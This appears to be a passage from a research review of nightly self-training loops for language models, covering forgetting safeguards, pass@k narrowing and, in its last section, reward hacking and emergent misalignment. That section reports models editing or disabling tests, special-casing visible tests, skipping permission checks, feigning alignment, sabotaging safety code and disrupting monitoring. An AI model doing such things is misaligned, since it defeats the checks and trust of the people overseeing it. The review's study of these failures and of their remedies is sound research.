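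Part of the difference may come from the learning rate. All the adapters used the same rate, which Zheng and colleagues chose for the lowest training loss, without regard to forgetting. An Adam-type optimiser moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so a larger adapter, which has more weights, probably changes the model more. A lower rate might have greatly reduced forgetting at rank 64.

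The effect of rank was also much weaker in mathematics. After one pass over 94,000 worked solutions, general scores fell by 2.2 points at rank 16 and 1.6 at rank 32. Zheng and colleagues suggest that maths training draws on skills the model already has, as self-training does, instead of adding new facts. However, the maths adapters also used a learning rate 20 times lower, which could also explain the weaker effect.

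Adapters do not always forget less than full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that an adapter on a 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more. Prashant and colleagues found that adapters did better on the general tests, but on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 16.4 points with an adapter and 13.9 with full fine-tuning.

### Replay

Replay adds a second term to the loss:

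$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{lesson}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old examples. Replay protects only the skills that those examples use. Kongsilp's system replays recent lessons, so on WebShop the replayed examples cover shopping but not unrelated skills such as French.

Replaying the base model's original training data would cover much more, but few operators have access to it. Marek and colleagues instead have the model generate its own replay data. They prompt a frozen copy with only the start-of-text marker, and the copy generates text according to its own probabilities. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced a clinical-trial report, a retelling of Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

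The trainer can use these texts as ordinary training targets, or penalise any change in the model's probabilities for each next token:

$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. On self-generated text, the two versions have the same gradient on average, but the KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one in the sample.

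In a toy test, a 2-million-parameter model learned four tasks one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when trained with self-generated replay. Replay also made training faster by allowing a high learning rate without much forgetting.

The largest experiment trained the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replay data came from Llama itself or from another model's training data. Using the other model's data as ordinary targets caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because Llama also had to learn that unfamiliar material.

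Replay worked less well for Thinking Machines. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in the model's own replies to chat prompts:

| Training | Questions about company documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

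No mix kept instruction following at its original level. Thinking Machines used the replies as ordinary training targets, which may explain why its result differs from Marek and colleagues', although the two studies also tested different skills.

The last row shows a repair made after the initial training. The updated model answers chat prompts, and further training moves its probabilities towards those of the original model. This restored most of the lost ability without removing the new knowledge.

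#### When the model has no room left

Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store roughly 2–4 bits of information per parameter. In their experiments with a KL penalty, a 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by losing some English.

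This limit may matter most for small models on phones and laptops, which are often trained on far more text per parameter than large models. Qwen3-0.6B, the model in most of Kongsilp's runs, was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter. But Marek and colleagues mostly used models with at most 46 million parameters, and they did not measure the spare capacity of any released model.

#### Which version should write the replay?

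In a nightly loop, replay text generated by the previous night's model preserves that model's behaviour, including any damage from earlier nights. Generating the text with the base model avoids this, but may undo some of what the model has since learned. Marek and colleagues mostly studied a single new task, so their results do not show which approach works better over hundreds of updates.

### Penalties and averaging

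#### KL penalties

A KL penalty can also apply to the lessons themselves, as is common in reinforcement learning. The trainer then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

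$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. If the reference model's answers pass 30% of the time, the pass rate rises to 76% and stays there, however long training continues.

The penalty limits total drift only if the reference stays fixed. If the operator uses last night's model as the reference and trains fully each night, the penalty limits only how far the model drifts per night. The odds of passing then rise by a factor of 7.4 every night, which takes the pass rate from 30% to 76%, 96% and then 99.4% over three nights.

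A KL penalty on the lesson questions does not directly protect other skills. To protect those, the trainer must measure KL divergence on old material, as Marek and colleagues do with replay. A weak penalty may not be enough even on the lessons, since a small one did not stop the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment.

#### Penalties on weight changes

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it harder to change the weights that mattered most for old tasks:

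$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{lesson}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ is. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of answers to old questions, taken with respect to that weight. If one weight has an $F_i$ of 100 and another has 1, the penalty for changing the first is 100 times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount. The trainer needs old questions to calculate $F_i$, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the model moves away from $\theta^{\text{old}}$. The formula also treats each weight separately, although two changes that are harmless alone may do damage together.

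Prashant and colleagues tested a simpler penalty that treats every weight as equally important. It reduced forgetting from 9.6 to 5.4 points on Qwen3-4B and from 9.0 to 6.4 on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of learning. Luo and colleagues protected the weights that had moved most in earlier tasks. Their method is closer to elastic weight consolidation, and it helped across five tasks.

#### Averaging with the base weights

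After training, an operator can also mix the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If all the changes are in an adapter merged into a single weight change, averaging with the base model multiplies that change by $\alpha$. Averaging every night would limit total drift. If each night adds a change of length $d$ and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the weights can never move more than $9d$ from the base model. But averaging also shrinks the change from each old lesson by 10% a night, so after 22 nights only about a tenth of it remains.

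Averaging the weights of two models does not necessarily give behaviour halfway between theirs, and it can make forgetting worse. In the comparison by Prashant and colleagues, averaging more than doubled forgetting on Llama-3-8B, and the instruction-following score fell by 50 points. They chose the settings for accuracy on the new facts, so a mix closer to the base model might have done less damage.

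### Self-distillation

A loop that trains on a stored answer also trains on its exact wording. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which avoids copying the answer directly. SDFT works like Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, but the teacher copy of the model has a demonstration of a good answer in its prompt instead of feedback on a failed attempt.

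The teacher has to be good at the task without differing much from the base model. On tool-use questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher, which is the model given a demonstration, was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues then taught one model tool use, science and medicine in turn, over about 700 steps. The model kept each skill while learning the next with SDFT, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. The model still lost some general ability with SDFT, which needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.9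 points with a 14-billion-parameter model but did 3.3 points worse with a 3-billion-parameter one.

In a self-training loop, a verified answer could serve as the demonstration. The published tests used expert demonstrations, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave flawed demonstrations to future work. A wrong answer that passes verification could degrade the teacher's output, just as it degrades ordinary training.

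#### Mixed results from later tests

Later studies are less encouraging. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that giving the teacher extra information, such as a solution, worsened models that reason at length. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that a related method learned new tasks faster but did not prevent forgetting and sometimes collapsed on unfamiliar tasks.

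In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a version of SDFT preserved skills across three unrelated tasks. But when the model learned monthly changes to Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Unlike the original method, this version used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which may have passed errors from one stage to the next.

The context given to the teacher also affects drift. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) gave a frozen teacher a demonstration, feedback on an attempt, or a rephrased question. Each kind of context came from a larger model, the model itself with a verifier, or the model itself without one. They trained a separate adapter for each of these nine combinations on each of three question sets, making 27 adapters.

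Drift, measured as KL(updated‖base) per token, ranged from 0.02 nats for rephrased maths questions to 4.10 nats for demonstrations on logic puzzles. Changing the context while keeping the source fixed typically changed drift by a factor of 7.2, compared with 1.4 for changing the source while keeping the kind of context fixed.

But the drift barely predicted forgetting. Average scores on five general tests changed by at most 3.0 points, and their rank correlation with KL per token was only −0.19. The correlation with KL per answer was stronger, at −0.48, which suggests that an operator should measure both. Each adapter trained for 861 steps from a single random seed, so the experiment provides little evidence about forgetting over a longer run.

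### What survives many updates in a row?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested retention directly. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact, they merged the adapter into the weights and trained a new one on the next. At the end, they asked new questions about the first 19 facts:

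| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the direction of KL |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

All the distillation runs used the same varied prompts, so training on the model's own answers helped, but less than training on good examples. Even with the best method, the model lost more than half of what it had learned from that training.

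A further experiment showed that the later updates caused most of the forgetting. The model learned one fact and then ten others. It answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

A likely reason is that weight updates towards a single wording add up, while those from varied examples partly cancel out. This is also why repeated training on a stored answer is risky. O'Neill and colleagues confirm that repetition changed the weights more, but they did not control for this. In a self-training loop, training on several different correct answers to a question may therefore be safer than making many passes over one.

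The repeated-statement model had apparently lost access to the old facts more than it had erased them from its weights. When it failed every question about a fact, the original statement still typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, such as its name or claim.

Separating the adapters did not help. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that made each new adapter respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. Accuracy on harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The adapters hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so overlap was probably not the main problem.

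Changing how the training problems are presented may do more to prevent forgetting. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on four areas of mathematics, one after another. They added a familiar procedure to each problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify the result". This reduced a Qwen model's average forgetting of the earlier areas from 42.4 to 7.1 points. It made almost no difference for a Llama model, which had forgotten much less (4.4 and 4.1 points).

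The table lists the longest test of each safeguard. The year-long run tested only shopping, and it combined a constant learning rate, a small adapter and replay, so it does not show what each contributed.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Main cost | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low constant learning rate | Forgetting; slows damage from wrong lessons | More updates for the same learning | 365 nights at 0.0001 (Kongsilp) |
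| Rate that decays over the whole loop | Forgetting; limits damage from later wrong lessons | Later lessons have little effect | 14 nights (Kongsilp) |
| Small adapter | Forgetting, at low rank | Less room for new facts | 365 nights at rank 8 (Kongsilp) |
| Replay of recent lessons | Forgetting of those lessons | Extra training; repeats any wrong lessons | 365 nights (Kongsilp) |
| Self-generated replay | Forgetting | Generating text and training on it | Four toy tasks in a row (Marek and colleagues) |
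| KL penalty on the lessons | Narrowing; limits the effect of wrong lessons | Less learning | Over 600 updates, ending in collapse (Shafayat and colleagues) |
| Penalty on important weights | Forgetting | Estimating which weights matter | Five tasks in a row (Luo and colleagues) |
| Averaging with the base model | Forgetting, in theory | Weakens what the model has learned | One task, where forgetting increased (Prashant and colleagues) |
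| SDFT | Forgetting | About 2.5 times the computation | Three skills, about 700 steps (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues) |
| Varied examples | Forgetting | Writing many examples per lesson | 20 facts in a row (O'Neill and colleagues) |

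## Does the loop add ability or only concentrate it?

A self-training loop can train only on answers that the model has produced. If training raises a model's success on a problem from one try in 50 to one in two, users get correct answers far more often, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

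### How pass@k separates the two

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1, averaged over a test, measures how reliable the model is. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ is closer to the share of questions the model can solve at all.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easier and half are harder, and training raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 60% on the easier ones but lowers it from 2% to 0.2% on the harder ones.

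| Tries per question | Base: easier | Base: harder | Base: average | Trained: easier | Trained: harder | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% | 0.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 14.9% | 35.9% | 99.9% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 72.6% | 86.2% | 100% | 12.0% | 56.0% |

Single-answer accuracy is five times as high after training, but the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 tries has fallen from 86% to 56%. An operator who tested only one answer per question would see the improvement and miss the decline.

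*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanded ability as solving at least one problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of tries. No experiment can fully establish this, because a run of failures never proves that the chance of success is zero. A model with a 2% chance of success per try has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row. In practice, researchers compare the base and trained models at a fixed number of tries.

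Pass@k also depends only on $p$, so a model that uses five correct methods can score the same as one that uses a single method. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct answers. The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after GRPO, but pass@8 and pass@32 did not differ clearly between the two models.

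### A loop with an exact checker

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, applied this test to a self-training loop. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to work out a short text-processing program from examples, such as one that turns "Zoe Lee" into "L" and "Al Roy" into "R". Each round had four steps:

1. A script wrote random programs and ran them on made-up names, dates and email addresses. Every task therefore had a solution, but the model never trained on the script's own program.
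2. The model saw two examples per task and wrote several candidate programs.
3. An interpreter ran the candidates on those examples and on hidden ones, and accepted only programs that gave exactly the right output.
4. The trainer fine-tuned the next version of the model on that round's accepted programs.

Strozzi did four training runs of two rounds each, then tested the models on 200 easy and 200 hard tasks. The "base model" is the model before the first round, when it already had an adapter trained on this kind of program.

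On the easy tasks, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8 points. On average, the gains shrank in the second round, whereas they might have grown if the loop were building on new abilities.

The table gives the scores from one run:

| Tasks | Base, 8 tries | Trained, 8 tries | Base, 64 tries | Trained, 64 tries |
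|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

In all four runs, the trained model scored higher than the base model with 8 tries but lower with 64. On the easy tasks, going from 8 to 64 tries raised the base model's score by 22 points but the trained model's by only 8.5.

The model did not collapse, and the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05. The model could still have narrowed, because a model that solves some tasks more often also produces more correct programs for them, while it can stop solving tasks that it rarely solved before.

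The experiment covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, one artificial programming language and two rounds. Strozzi also suggests that the exact checker may contribute to the result, since it rewards only programs the model can already write.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow or widen the range?

Reinforcement learning had already produced the same crossover in larger models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

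The base model may have guessed some of its correct answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school-maths questions it had solved. For 24 of the 25 questions, the reasoning was sound in at least one solution.

The loss grew as training went on. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

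| Training steps | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, during which the score at 256 tries fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another 3.2 points, but the score at 256 tries fell by 4.4 points.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can add ability. According to Strozzi's summary, it raised pass@k at every $k$, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The training ran for thousands of steps on a wide variety of tasks, used a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model.

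Strozzi doubts some evidence of this kind. In his own test, the base model seemed unable to solve some types of task when there were only three to five examples of each, but it solved 5–38% of tasks of those types in a larger sample.

Later studies support both sides. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19. The trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but had not tried ProRL's recipe.

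*KARL* (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search through documents and answer questions, and found that training widened the range of questions it could solve. After three rounds, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. In a related experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed 16 times became at least partly solvable after training, and no question went from always solved to never solved. But 16 attempts may be too few to show the base model overtaking the trained one, since Strozzi's trained model was also ahead at 8.

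| Study | Training | Number of tries compared | Who solved more at the largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strozzi | Two rounds of fine-tuning on accepted answers | 64 | Base model |
| Yue and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, mostly on one subject at a time | 128–1,024 | Base model |
| *What Broke & Why* | A standard reinforcement learning recipe | 64 | Base model, by one problem |
| *KARL* | Three large rounds of reinforcement learning on search tasks | 16 | Trained model |

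A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because it may lose the ability to solve more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

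### How can training on old answers solve new problems?

One way the loop can add ability is by making a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which brings longer problems within reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it has a 0.0014% chance of completing 50 steps in a row, and less than a 0.1% chance of doing so even once in 64 tries. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 7.7%, and 64 tries almost always produce a solution.

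The model still needs some way to combine the steps. In the synthetic experiments of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning helped only models that already sometimes produced a complete solution, and mastering the individual steps was not enough.

Learning from rejected answers may also matter. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on puzzles that involve shortening a string of symbols by applying rewriting rules. On the hardest puzzles, applying the rules one at a time took more text than the model could write, so it had to combine several rules into one valid step. The base model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries per puzzle.

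Fine-tuning on accepted answers improved the model quickly and then levelled off, while GRPO was slower but kept improving, especially on the hardest puzzles. The checker tested only the format and the final symbol, so an accepted solution could contain an invalid step. Fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the whole solution, including that step. GRPO also compared successes with failures on the same puzzle, which made steps that were common in failures less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion in ability when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. A loop that ignores rejected answers is closer to the fine-tuning method, so it is less likely to learn to solve new problems this way.

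### Why narrowing matters more in a loop that never stops

A developer who trains a model once can stop when accuracy levels off, and if users see only one answer, the extra accuracy may be worth some loss of variety in what the model can produce. In a continuing loop, that loss also reduces the variety of training examples for the next round.

Suppose the model in the first example answers 100 questions once each, half of them easier and half harder. Before training, it gets about five easier questions and one harder question right, so the harder questions supply about a sixth of the correct answers it can train on. After training, it gets an average of 30 easier questions and 0.1 harder ones right, so the harder questions supply only about one correct answer in 300. Kongsilp's airline tasks came to dominate the training data in a similar way.

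Chen and colleagues measured this effect over 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Questions the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight tries made up 16.0% of the training weight at first and 64.3% by the end. Between the fifth and last passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Methods can disappear within a single question too. Take the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time. In a simple policy-gradient model, the average push on a method's raw score is proportional to

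$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the method's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. The push is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for method A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for method B, so A pulls ahead although both are correct. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that in this simplified setting, without a KL penalty, the model eventually settles on one of the equally good methods.

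Chance alone can have the same effect. Suppose 2% of a model's correct answers to a question use a rare method, and the loop keeps ten correct answers per round. The chance that none of the ten uses the rare method is 82%. If the next version copies the mix it was trained on, it will never use that method, so no later filter can select it. Over many rounds of such copying, the rare method has a 2% chance of becoming the only one and a 98% chance of disappearing.

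Real models don't always narrow this way. In Rath and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the model's own answers made its outputs more varied, while GRPO made them less varied. They cite another study in which GRPO made the output of larger models more random.

### Can an operator keep the range wide?

#### Limits on easy questions

Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct answers per problem, which limits how many training examples an easy problem can supply. Chen and colleagues tested stricter limits during reinforcement learning. One variant skipped every question that the model got right in at least six of eight tries. Another, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weighted questions by how much an update might still improve pass@16. The weight is 6.0 for a question with no correct answers in eight tries, 2.1 for one correct answer, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. Questions with four or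 more get no update.

| Training | Minerva, 1 try | Minerva, 256 tries | OlympiadBench, 1 try | OlympiadBench, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 80.9% | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 20 passes | 38.9% | 77.9% | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| Stop after 5 passes | 36.0% | 79.4% | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| Skip questions with at least 6 of 8 correct | 35.0% | 80.8% | 37.9% | 77.2% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 78.5% |

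The weighted method kept the base model's range and most of the gain in accuracy. But it puts the most weight on questions with no correct answers, where training can only make wrong answers less likely. A loop that trains only on accepted answers cannot use those questions, though it could still skip the easy ones.

Limiting the training answers too tightly can also hurt performance. When Rath and colleagues kept only the shortest correct answer to each question, the fine-tuned model scored 3 to 3.5 points lower than the starting model on hard maths problems, whether it had one, two or four tries.

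#### More weight on rare solutions

Yuan and colleagues kept correct solutions only if they used different equations, which gives rare methods more influence. The model still has to produce those methods first. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) therefore asked Qwen3-4B to list several approaches to a programming problem and then write a solution for each. They left the instruction to use a particular approach out of the training data.

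In one experiment, the model was trained and tested on problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 tries. On two benchmarks not used in training, the base model's average pass@64 was 5.2%. Fine-tuning on ordinary correct answers raised this to at most 8.0%, even with 64 samples per problem. Fine-tuning on four deliberately varied answers per problem raised it to 15.5% or 17.5%, depending on how the model listed the approaches.

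Training only on the varied answers that were wrong still gave 12.8% or 14.8%. This suggests the model learned to try different approaches as well as how to solve particular problems. The experiment used one round of training, so it does not show whether the variety would last over repeated rounds.

#### Harder questions

Harder questions help only if the model can learn something from them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many tries a model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, a teacher supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, and the model then trained with reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Average pass@256 across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose by 9.8 points, but fell by 0.5 points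 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions added outside information, so this result doesn't show that a model can extend its abilities on its own.

A model can also write new questions for itself. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model wrote programming problems and a formal verifier checked its solutions. Constantly changing the examples in the question-writing prompt produced 2.26 times as many solvable training questions as keeping them fixed.

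#### Mixing in earlier weights

Dang and colleagues restored variety to a fine-tuned model's answers by equally averaging its weights from early and late in fine-tuning. In their maths experiments with models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, pass@1 kept rising during fine-tuning, while pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The averaged model had high accuracy and gave varied answers. Sampling more randomly from the late model also increased variety, but lowered accuracy.

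Averaging increased forgetting in tests by Prashant and colleagues, but they mixed in the original base model and measured unrelated skills, whereas Dang and colleagues used an early fine-tuned version and tested only mathematics. With further reinforcement learning, their averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data than either the early or the late version. An operator might therefore average the weights between rounds, although Dang and colleagues did not test repeated averaging, and they fine-tuned on an existing dataset instead of the model's own answers.

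## Can a correct answer carry unwanted behaviour into the weights?

A test suite can show that a program works, but not whether the model took a shortcut, reasoned badly or should have refused the request. Training covers every token of an accepted answer, so the model learns any tone, habits and hidden mistakes in it along with the result.

Like the blind-spot errors described earlier, an unwanted habit spreads if answers that contain it pass verification more often than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes changes on a server and skips a permission check in 20% of its attempts. It succeeds in 90% of the attempts that skip the check but only 60% of the others, because the check sometimes stops it. Out of 100 attempts, 18 succeed without the check and 48 succeed with it, so 27% of the training examples skip it. If the next version copies that mix and the success rates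 stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of skipping by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After four rounds, the agent skips the check in 56% of its attempts, even though every training example completed its task.

### Answers that pass by exploiting the checker

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. A model asked for a sorting function might write code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs (special-casing). It might also end the program with a success code before any test runs, or edit the tests.

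An exploit that switches off the tests works on every problem, whereas an honest mistake passes only where the tests happen to miss it. If each model version reproduces the previous version's mix of accepted answers, exploits that start at 1.2% of attempts overtake honest attempts in round 42 when honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, in round 7 at 50%, and in round 3 at 20%. Exploits therefore have the biggest advantage on hard tasks.

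The starting figure of 1.2% comes from a real filter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test, and let them rewrite both. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. When it could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes changed the test so that any answer would pass. The filter kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, including about 190 of these hacks, or 1.2%.

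Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then trained them with reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test. After fine-tuning alone, the models almost never hacked the puzzle. During reinforcement learning, several learned to hack it within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96%. The same model did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack in either case.

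The hacks also resembled the ones in the data. Almost all of the Qwen model's hacks disabled the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered hacking by itself changed the puzzle's target number. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, the Qwen model began to special-case the visible tests, and hacks rose from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed those tests.

In a self-training loop, unlike in this experiment, the answers come from the model itself, and there may be no reinforcement learning, the stage at which hacking increased sharply. But repeated training on fresh accepted answers acts much like reinforcement learning, as explained earlier, so many rounds could have a similar effect. A single round of fine-tuning is less dangerous, at least until someone trains the model further.

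Removing the hacks before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model truly solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also reduced hacking, and the strongest penalty cut it from 38% to 15% on HumanEval. A strict instruction not to touch the tests stopped the hacking, but the model also stopped solving puzzles.

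Every hack in this puzzle involved editing a file, so simply comparing the files before and after would catch it. Special-casing does not change the test files, so catching it requires tests the model has not seen.

### Can clean answers teach hacking?

Filtering out every answer that hacks may not stop a model from learning to hack. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal describes sampling answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarding those that hacked, and training the model on the rest without that prompt. The model became more likely to hack, even on new problems of the same kind.

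A likely explanation is that the model trained on the reasoning before the final answers as well as on the answers themselves, which were honest. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. An operator who samples answers under one system prompt and trains on them under another runs the same risk.

### Does learning to hack change other behaviour?

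In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also produced this effect with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to reward hack leads to other unwanted behaviour. They told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through extra training on documents describing them, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to hack, and in unrelated tests it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Three measures countered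 this misalignment: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, then dropping that instruction afterwards ("inoculation prompting").

A replication with open models gave weaker and less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used programming problems with three working exploits and models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. These are the results for the models that learned about the exploits from documents and went on to use them:

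| Model and run | Average misalignment over all tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

One test accounts for most of the increase. The 7-billion-parameter model also became somewhat more misaligned in a control run without working exploits, so hacking was not the only cause. Two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family did not learn to hack from the documents.

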